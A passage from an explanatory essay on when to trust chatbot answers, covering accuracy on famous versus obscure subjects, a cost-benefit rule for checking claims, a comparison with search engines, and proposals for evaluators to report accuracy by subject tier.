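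Findings from Vykopal and colleagues fit this explanation. GPT-5 switched automatically to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 86% of the rated sources it cited were credible, compared with 70% in the others. The switch was automatic, so the difference could partly reflect which questions triggered it. The reader still has to check whether the new answer matches its sources.

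### Three requests

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about the Yangtze and gets an answer with no links. The answer came from the model's training data, but many people have independently described the river, and nobody disputes where it runs. The main facts are probably right, and the reader can quickly check any important figure in an encyclopedia. Even references, which models often make up, may be safer on well-established subjects. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were made up when the questions were about science with broad consensus. If the reader then asks about a recent flood or a minor gorge, they should start the procedure again, because those subjects have far less coverage.

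When a chatbot answers a question about the Pequonnock River from memory, the answer is best used as a list of things to look up. The reader could ask twice more and discard any detail that changes, but it is more effective to find a good document, such as a state agency survey, and have the chatbot summarise it. If a search finds only one page on the river's fish, the reader can name the page and report what it says, without claiming that it is true. A second page would help only if its writer had a separate source.

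A reader who asks a chatbot about modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND) can be fairly confident that it will state the equations correctly and say that Mordehai Milgrom proposed the theory in 1983. Asking again won't show whether the answer is balanced, because the chatbot may favour the same side each time. The reader can instead ask why MOND explains the motion of stars in galaxies better than dark matter does, and then, in a new conversation, why dark matter explains it better. If the chatbot agrees both times, the question's wording determined the answer. The reader can then ask which view most astronomers hold and which observations each theory has trouble explaining, and compare the reply with a recent review. The chatbot can help find that review, but the reader needs a specialist's judgement of how well the evidence supports each theory.

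### How much checking is worth the trouble?

The more claims someone relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If errors are independent and each claim has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that all *n* claims are right is *pⁿ*. The table sets *p* to GPT-5's precision on the best-known disasters (88%) and the least-known rivers (50%).

| Claims the reader relies on | All right, at 88% | All right, at 50% |
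|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 68% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 0.1% |

Errors often aren't independent, because a model that has confused two rivers will get several facts wrong together. If the three claims were always all right or all wrong, the chances in the second row would be 88% and 50%. If errors overlapped as little as possible, they would be 64% and zero. Whatever the pattern, someone who relies on three claims at 50% precision has at best an even chance of all three being right. The true chances are somewhat better than the table suggests, since some of the claims that failed GPT-5's test were probably true.

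The cost of a mistake matters as much as its probability. A check is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *d* is the chance that the check catches an error, *L* is the loss from acting on the error, and *c* is the time or money spent on the check, in the same units as *L*. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors. If a claim has an 88% chance of being right, the check is worth doing when a mistake would waste more than about 104 minutes. If the chance is 50%, that threshold falls to 25 minutes.

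A reader who is just curious about a river's length doesn't need to check the answer. Someone planning to change the dose of a medicine should ask a doctor or pharmacist, even if the drug is well known, because the possible harm is so great that a small chance of error justifies the effort.

### Compared with what?

This advice may seem to hold chatbots to a standard that the alternatives don't meet either. A person who distrusts a chatbot's account of the Pequonnock will probably turn to a search engine, which may return automatically generated pages, or to a short encyclopedia article that nobody has corrected in years. Compared with these sources, a flawed chatbot answer can still be the best one available.

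Good evidence supports this objection. In NPR's test, search links failed to challenge false stories more often than chatbots did. Caulfield now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI mode to find new sources outside his own field. He calls chatbots with web access a "good way for users to start to investigate", which falls short of recommending that users rely on their answers.

Other evidence favours ordinary search. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about subjects such as gardening and health from chatbots or from web searches. Chatbot users learned faster but gained shallower knowledge and fewer concrete facts. When they then wrote advice, other people rated it as less informative and less trustworthy. The experiments measured what people learned,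 so chatbot users could have learned less even if the answers they received were accurate.

On niche subjects, a list of search results also has the advantage of showing how much has been written, which accuracy scores don't measure. Someone who sees two real articles and eight property listings can tell that there is little information available. A chatbot can turn the same results into five smooth paragraphs, and the reader may never learn how little material they were based on.

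The better choice also depends on what the reader will do with the answer. Suppose a short encyclopedia article makes five claims about an obscure river, all true, while a chatbot makes 27, of which 14 are true. The chatbot has supplied nearly three times as many true facts, along with 13 false ones. Its answer is more useful to someone who will check each claim before using it, but worse for someone who will believe all of it. The study by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that most people could not pick out the false claims just by reading them.

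Sometimes a reader has a much better option than a chatbot or a search engine. A librarian may know of a local history that was never put online, and a patients' association may know which doctors have treated a rare disorder. In other cases the realistic alternative is not knowing the answer, which may be better than acting on an invented fact.

### What evaluators could do

Readers have to judge an answer's reliability for themselves partly because most published test scores combine famous and obscure subjects, and the score depends on the mix. If 90% of a test's questions concern famous subjects, on which a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and 10% concern obscure ones, on which it is right 50% of the time, the overall score is 90.5%. That score would badly mislead someone who asks only about obscure subjects.

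Evaluators could report accuracy separately for the head, torso and tail, as Sun and colleagues and Braslavski and colleagues did for answers from memory. These figures are most needed for current chatbots with web search. The tests have to be fairly large, because with 200 questions per tier and accuracy near 50%, the gap between two tiers has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,100 questions per tier.

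For each tier, evaluators could also publish the guess rate and the share of important facts that the answers omit. A chatbot that rarely makes mistakes about obscure subjects because it says little about them would suit some readers and not others. Evaluators should count claims that the evidence contradicts separately from claims that nobody could verify, since readers should respond to them differently.

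Tests of cited answers could follow Vykopal and colleagues, who measured whether a page supports a claim and then whether the page comes from a credible source. For niche subjects, these tests would need a better way to judge small websites than a list of ratings, such as having people who know the subject examine a sample of the pages.

Evaluators could test readers along with chatbots. They could give people an answer with a known number of errors, let them check it in different ways for ten minutes, and count the errors they found with each method. A second group could research the same question with an ordinary search engine, which would address the objection by providing a fair comparison.

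The same kind of test could show whether better warnings help. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at ratings where the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were no better at answering the questions themselves, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the correct one. But they could still use the warning to decide which claims to check first.
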